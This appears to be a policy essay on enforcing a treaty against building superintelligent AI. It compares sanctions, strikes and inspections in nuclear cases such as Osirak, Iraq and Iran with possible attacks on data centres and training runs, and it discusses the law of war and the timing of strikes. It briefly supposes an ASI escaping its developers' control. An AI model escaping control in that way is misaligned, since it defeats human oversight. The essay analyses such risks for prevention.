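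Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) found that the threat of sanctions deterred countries that depended on the United States from seeking nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s, the United States began threatening by law to cut off aid to countries that bought or sold the technology for making bomb fuel. Countries that depended on it rarely started nuclear weapons programmes after that. Those that did start tended to depend on it less, so the sanctions that followed usually failed. South Korea and Taiwan, which already had programmes and relied on American protection, both backed down under pressure. On this evidence, the threat of losing access to AI chips might keep most countries from breaking an AI treaty. It would be least likely to deter the United States, which designs the chips, and China, which is learning to make them.

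### The time the responses took

| Case | Starting point | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | IAEA finding, April 1993 | First UN sanctions | 13½ years |
| Russia | Public accusation, July 2014 | American withdrawal | 5 years |
| Iran | Exposure of Natanz, August 2002 | First UN sanctions | 4 years 4 months |
| Iran | Snapback notice, August 2025 | UN sanctions restored | 30 days |
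| North Korea | American disclosure, October 2002 | Decision to stop fuel oil | 29 days |
| Syria | Sarin attack, August 2013 | Disarmament agreement | 24 days |
| Syria | Sarin attack, April 2017 | Missile strike | 3 days |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need 29 days for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the run started on the day of a snapback notice, it would finish a day before the sanctions returned. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need three days, and only the 2017 missile strike was that fast. Diplomats had years to respond to nuclear programmes because centrifuges and reactors take a long time to build. The comparable period for AI is the time a violator spends collecting chips and building a data centre.

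The quicker responses did not need the Security Council to agree to act after the breach. The Council had approved the snapback of sanctions ten years in advance, the oil consortium controlled its own deliveries, and the United States could fire missiles without anyone else's approval. Chip exporters joining an AI treaty could similarly promise at the outset to stop deliveries as soon as an independent technical body reported a breach.

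A coalition against a violator might also be easier to assemble than it was for nuclear weapons. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's, because the weapons did not threaten them. An ASI would threaten everybody, whoever built it. But governments would have to believe this before they joined a coalition for that reason, and a friend of the violator might expect to share in the benefits.

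Acting faster would not have been enough to stop North Korea, because Kim Jong Un and his father regarded nuclear weapons as protection against an American invasion, and sanctions could not replace that. South Korea and Taiwan could give up their programmes because they had American protection, and Iran's leaders could accept limits in 2015 because they kept an enrichment industry. A government that wanted ASI mainly because it feared a rival's project might settle for proof that the rival had stopped, but one that wanted to dominate its rivals would not.

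## What attacks on banned programmes have achieved, and what data centres change

States that lost patience with diplomacy have sometimes attacked banned programmes. Most of these attacks destroyed their targets, but their lasting effect depended on what the attacked government still wanted and could still do afterwards.

### Osirak and the programme that followed it

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician and wrecked the reactor, which Iraq never rebuilt.

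Israel had feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from new Iraqi sources, including accounts by the programme's scientists, that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had no organised programme to build one. Osirak was a poor place to make plutonium in secret because French engineers worked there and the IAEA inspected it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him in charge of a secret programme to enrich uranium.

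Enrichment was harder than making plutonium in a reactor bought from France, so the raid caused a delay. But Iraq now had a real weapons programme that inspectors did not know about. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, said the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the raid, though some of his other claims proved unreliable.

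Defenders of the raid doubt that Saddam needed provoking to seek a bomb. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), by Hal Brands and David Palkki, uses captured Iraqi records to show that since the late 1970s he had talked of using an Iraqi bomb to neutralise Israel's while he fought a conventional war. If so, he would probably have tried to get plutonium from Osirak eventually, and might have had some when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, later thanked the Israeli air force commander who had planned the raid for making his job easier.

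Both accounts can be right. The raid closed the quickest route to a bomb and made Saddam more determined to take a slower one. He was stopped before he got one because he invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which nobody in Israel could have counted on in 1981.

### Bombers and inspectors in Iraq

When the air campaign against Iraq began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. UN inspectors later found more than 20. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) concluded that the bombing had done little more than inconvenience the nuclear programme, mainly because the planners had not known where most of it was.

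Inspectors did much more. Under the ceasefire terms, they destroyed the main enrichment and weapons-design buildings, removed all the known weapons-usable uranium by early 1994, and supervised the destruction of nearly 40,000 chemical munitions. Iraq resisted the inspections. In September 1991 its troops surrounded 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they had found papers describing the nuclear weapons programme. The Security Council backed the inspectors, the United States had aircraft within reach and had threatened to use them, and Iraq let the inspectors leave with the papers. The threat of force got inspectors into buildings that pilots could not have identified from the air.

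The combination broke down in 1998. Iraq stopped cooperating, the inspectors left, and from 16 to 19 December American and British forces hit about 100 targets in Operation Desert Fox. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set back Iraq's missile programme by at least a year. They also ended the inspections for nearly four years, during which American and British analysts came to believe that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had ended that programme in 1991 and never restarted it. The delay to the missiles seems to have been worth less than the inspections, because only the inspectors could have corrected the analysts' mistake.

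### A reactor in Syria and centrifuges in Iran

The strongest example in favour of bombing is Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007. The building, at al-Kibar in the eastern desert, resembled the reactor in which North Korea makes plutonium, and American officials said that North Koreans had helped to build it. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in one night, before it started operating. Syria cleared the rubble, put a new building on top and denied that the site had ever held a reactor. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor, and no public evidence shows that Syria built another.

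Syria was an unusually easy case. The project depended on one building and a foreign supplier, and Israel's silence afterwards let President Assad avoid retaliating for something he claimed had not existed. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State group later held the area, so without the raid it might have captured a reactor.

A state that makes its own equipment can recover quickly from sabotage, as Iran did after Stuxnet. The computer worm drove centrifuges at Natanz at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service. IAEA cameras recorded workers removing the old machines and bringing in new ones, and Iran had replaced most of the removed machines within about six months.

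Some American officials thought Stuxnet and related sabotage had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), compared this estimate with the IAEA's figures and found that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown over the period. She also thought the attack had made Iran more careful about protecting its plants. Her assessment and the officials' both depend on guessing how fast Iran would have expanded without the sabotage, but Stuxnet clearly did not stop the expansion.

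### The attacks on Iran in June 2025

The IAEA board's finding of 12 June 2025 rested mainly on Iran's failure to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites, most of them linked to work the agency thinks ended in the early 2000s. That day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

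Israel bombed Iranian nuclear and military sites for 12 days and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, and a ceasefire took hold on 24 June. Iran reported more than 1,000 deaths.

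President Trump announced that Iran's enrichment plants had been "completely and totally obliterated". An American official told NPR that an early intelligence assessment had found only "limited" damage to critical infrastructure at Fordow (Michigan Public, 2025). Defence intelligence analysts initially estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months (Fortune, 2025). Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff insisted that Iran could no longer develop a weapon and called the leak treasonous. In July the Pentagon put the delay at up to two years.

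American intelligence eventually settled on a figure in between. According to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, analysts thought Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb if it decided to before the attacks, and nine to twelve months after them. On these figures, the largest air campaign ever directed at a nuclear programme added about six months to the time Iran would need.

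That figure measures the time Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to do so. Eighteen months after the attacks, Iran is not known to have made that decision or to have resumed enrichment. *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no sign of work to repair or rebuild the bombed sites. The attacks wrecked the three enrichment plants known to be operating and may have convinced Iran's leaders that new ones would be bombed too. But Grossi added that satellites cannot replace inspectors on the ground, so nobody can be sure what Iran is doing out of sight.

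### The missing uranium

The attacks did not remove the uranium Iran had already enriched. Its 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Inspectors had sealed the material on their last visit, Grossi told UN News (2026), but until they return they cannot confirm that it is still there. The agency believes much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan. The attacks hit an entrance to the tunnels but appear to have left the complex largely unharmed, according to diplomats quoted in Kurdistan24's *IAEA Reports Iran Stored Near-Weapons-Grade Uranium Underground at Isfahan Nuclear Site*.

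The day after the American raids, IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said he expected "very significant" damage and asked for immediate access to the sites, according to UN News' *Iran-Israel crisis* (2025). Iran instead suspended cooperation with the agency and accused it of bias. A later agreement to resume inspections collapsed when the European powers restored UN sanctions. By January 2026, inspectors had visited all 13 declared sites that had not been attacked but none of the three that the United States had bombed, according to Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point*. The agency's guidance calls for monthly checks on uranium as highly enriched as Iran's.

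Before the attacks, the world knew how much uranium Iran had enriched to 60% and roughly where it was. The attacks left Iran without working enrichment plants of the old size, but the world no longer knows what has become of that uranium. A small hidden plant could finish enriching it, because most of the work of reaching weapons grade is already done at 60%. Whether the attacks were worth this loss of knowledge depends on how likely Iran was to build a bomb while inspectors were watching, a risk the American and Israeli governments judged very differently from the IAEA in its reports.

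### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to stop it from getting a nuclear bomb. Two days into the war, the IAEA (2026) had no indication that nuclear facilities had been hit, though later attacks hit some. After two months of fighting, American intelligence judged that Iran would still need about a year to make a bomb, the same as before the war.

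The war ended even the partial inspections. The IAEA stopped all fieldwork in Iran in February, and by June it had returned only to the Russian-built power station at Bushehr, according to Grossi's June statement to the IAEA board (2026). The fighting also endangered reactors outside Iran. On 17 May a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah power station in the United Arab Emirates, and the station had to use backup diesel generators. Radiation levels stayed normal.

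After a ceasefire on 8 April, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June to end the war and negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. It called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. But the two governments almost immediately disagreed in public over whether inspectors would visit the bombed sites, as The Free Press Journal's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026) reports. In July, American intelligence analysts concluded that continued strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The negotiators missed the 17 August deadline.

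In early December 2026 Iran and the United States are neither fully at war nor at peace. Iran says the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil, remains closed. The United States is blockading Iranian ports and escorting tankers. According to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, traffic through the strait has dropped from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day. American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island on 17 November. Qatar is still trying to revive the talks, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said the talks could resume if Washington was serious, according to Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

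Iran's uranium is still missing, and on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and complained that inspectors had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran says inspections cannot resume until the United States lifts its military threat (JNS, 2026, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*). The secretary of its national security council has also said that Iran is considering, but has not decided, whether to keep its long-standing ban on nuclear weapons if the fighting resumes (i24NEWS, 2026). Braut-Hegghammer's account of Iraq suggests that this remark should be taken seriously, though it may also be a bargaining move.

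### Three Amazon data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 (2 March in some accounts), Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, starting fires and cutting the power. The firefighting did further damage. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also damaged, perhaps because a drone struck something nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting large commercial data centres.

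*Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) reports that the disruption spread to banking, payments, food delivery, transport and logistics. Amazon urged customers to copy their data and move their work to other regions. Its Emirati sites were still not working normally on 11 March, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A company that had already copied its data abroad could carry on from there before the sites recovered, while one that kept everything in the Emirates had to wait.

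Iran said the sites supported its enemies' military and intelligence work, but published no evidence. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. Iranian news agencies then listed dozens of other sites in the region as "enemy technology infrastructure" suitable for attack, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026). Armies had previously left data centres alone, but within a few days both sides had attacked them.

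Iran's strikes are good evidence that data centres are easy to damage. A Shahed drone is usually thought to cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, whereas the United States used its heaviest conventional bombs at Fordow. But Iran's strikes don't show that bombing can stop an AI project, since nobody has suggested that Iran was trying to interrupt a training run.

### When a data centre is a military objective

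Even if a treaty's members had a lawful basis for using force against a violator, they would have to obey the law of armed conflict, which applies equally to aggressors and victims. It allows attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

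According to the analysis in Just Security, a data centre's contribution to military action is fairly easy to show, but the military advantage of attacking it is harder to show. A data centre that processes intelligence or runs military AI would qualify as a military target. A contract between its owner and an army is not enough, and neither is having once trained a model that soldiers now use, because the site itself must be serving the army or be due to serve it. When there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the site as civilian. An attacker also may not bomb a building to find out what was in it, which is roughly the purpose Iranian state television gave for the strikes.

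Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to the civilian part of a building that soldiers also use. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military objective, so an attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count it, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive. Under either view, the attacker must consider injuries and damage outside the building.

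In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers consider attacks on data centres generally prohibited and the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. A bomb cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building, and the others may hold patients' records or control water and electricity supplies. Moffet and Travers cite a 2021 fire at a single French data centre that took 3.6 million web pages offline. Just Security's lawyers would accept some attacks that Moffet and Travers would not, but neither analysis found public evidence that the Amazon sites were doing military work.

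Buzatu points out that cloud companies move work between sites automatically and hide the details for security, so an attacker usually cannot know what a building is processing at a given moment. She considers the presumption that a site is civilian sound, but attackers and their critics will often lack the facts to apply it.

An AI treaty would solve part of this problem. Inspectors at a declared site would have records of what the chips were doing, so a government could establish whether a hospital depended on them, but it would have to guess about a hidden site. A treaty would also make it more obvious that breaking a treaty does not turn a building into a military objective. If a company trained a forbidden model to sell to the public, its cluster would still be a civilian object, even though the training was illegal. An ASI that escaped its developers' control would involve no military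 use. A secret project run by an army would be a much clearer military objective, because its purpose would be military even before the model was ready.

The engineers inside would normally be civilians too. UNIDIR notes that they could lose their protection from attack if they took a direct part in hostilities, but supervising a training run in peacetime would hardly count as doing so.

### How data centres compare with nuclear plants

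In some ways a data centre is a better target than a centrifuge hall. UNIDIR describes the largest data centres as often the size of small cities, hard to hide and extremely expensive to defend. A frontier site can draw as much power as a large town and must get rid of the heat, so it could still be detected underground. Bombing a data centre releases no radiation, so an attacker need not strike before it starts operating, as Israel felt it had to with the Osirak reactor.

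Data centre parts may also be harder to replace. Iran could recover from Stuxnet because it built its own centrifuges. Most countries cannot make advanced AI chips, so a violator that lost 10,000 of them might be unable to replace them for years if exporters refused to resupply it. Large electrical transformers can take two years or more to arrive. An air strike combined with a chip embargo could therefore do lasting damage that neither would do alone. This would work much less well against China, and hardly at all against the United States.

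The first disadvantage of attacking data centres is that many civilians depend on commercial clouds, whereas few depended on Natanz. Training doesn't need to happen near users, so training clusters can be separate from the sites that serve banks and hospitals, and a treaty could require this separation. Moffet and Travers want states to keep military and civilian computing apart for a similar reason. A government that intended to cheat would do the opposite and put its forbidden training run in a data centre that also holds hospital records, because an attack there would look worse.

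The data centre a violator uses may also be in another country. UNIDIR warns that a state at war might feel compelled to hit sites in neutral territory to cut off its enemy's computing. A treaty's enforcers could be in the same position if a violator rented chips in a third country, and they would be bombing a host that might not have known about the violation. Asking the host to switch off the power would be far better.

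A strike could also end inspections, as happened in Iraq and Iran. Suppose a country has 100,000 declared chips under monitoring and 10,000 hidden ones. If other members bomb the hidden cluster and the country responds by expelling the inspectors, it still has 100,000 chips, now unmonitored, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. These would pose a larger danger than the chips the attack destroyed. Members would need a way to switch off the declared chips before attacking, or they would have to bomb those as well.

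### Training can be stopped, but a copied model cannot be recalled

After the June 2025 attacks, Iran's security chief, Ali Larijani, compared his country's nuclear programme to a stolen machine that its inventor can rebuild. "Once a technology is discovered, it can't be taken away," he said, according to Iran International. An AI developer would also keep its know-how after an attack, and it could keep the trained model as well. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. It would fit on a portable drive, or could be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second network link in under half an hour. Bombing left Iran's uranium unaccounted for, even though it was heavy, sealed and recorded by inspectors.

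The value of a strike changes over time. Suppose, for example, that a forbidden run takes 100 days and the violator would need 120 days to rebuild a destroyed cluster, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build.

| When the strike comes | What the violator has elsewhere | Delay to the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Just before training | Nothing | 120 days |
| Day 60 | Nothing | 180 days |
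| Day 60 | A saved copy of the unfinished model | 120 days |
| Day 60 | A saved copy and a spare cluster of the same size | A few days at most |
| Day 101 | A copy of the finished model | None |

A late strike would do the most damage if the violator had saved no copies of the model elsewhere, but a government expecting an attack would send copies abroad. A strike would then cause the same 120-day delay whether it came at the start of the run or on day 99, and no delay on day 101, after the run had ended. Waiting gives the attacker more time to gather evidence and negotiate, but each further day increases the risk that the run will finish before the strike. A rival often cannot know when the run will end, because developers can stop early if the model is already good enough.

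The example assumes that the violator can buy new chips. If it can't, every delay in the table except those in the last two rows might become indefinite. The spare cluster in the fourth row makes the biggest difference, so an attacker would have to find all the large clusters, not just the one in use. In 1991 the United States knew of two Iraqi nuclear sites out of more than 20.

Once the model has been copied, bombing could only limit where it runs. Moffet and Travers count more than 12,000 data centres worldwide, including 23 around Dubai and 15 in Tehran. Most are too small to train a frontier model, but many could run one. Bombing every such site in a violator's country would be an attack on its banks, hospitals and government offices, and would still miss copies on servers abroad.

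A strike would achieve most before training ended, and preferably before it began, when the target might be an unfinished building that its owner said was for weather forecasting. The legal case for treating the site as a military objective would be strongest later, after an army had started to use the model, but by then there would be copies of the model elsewhere.
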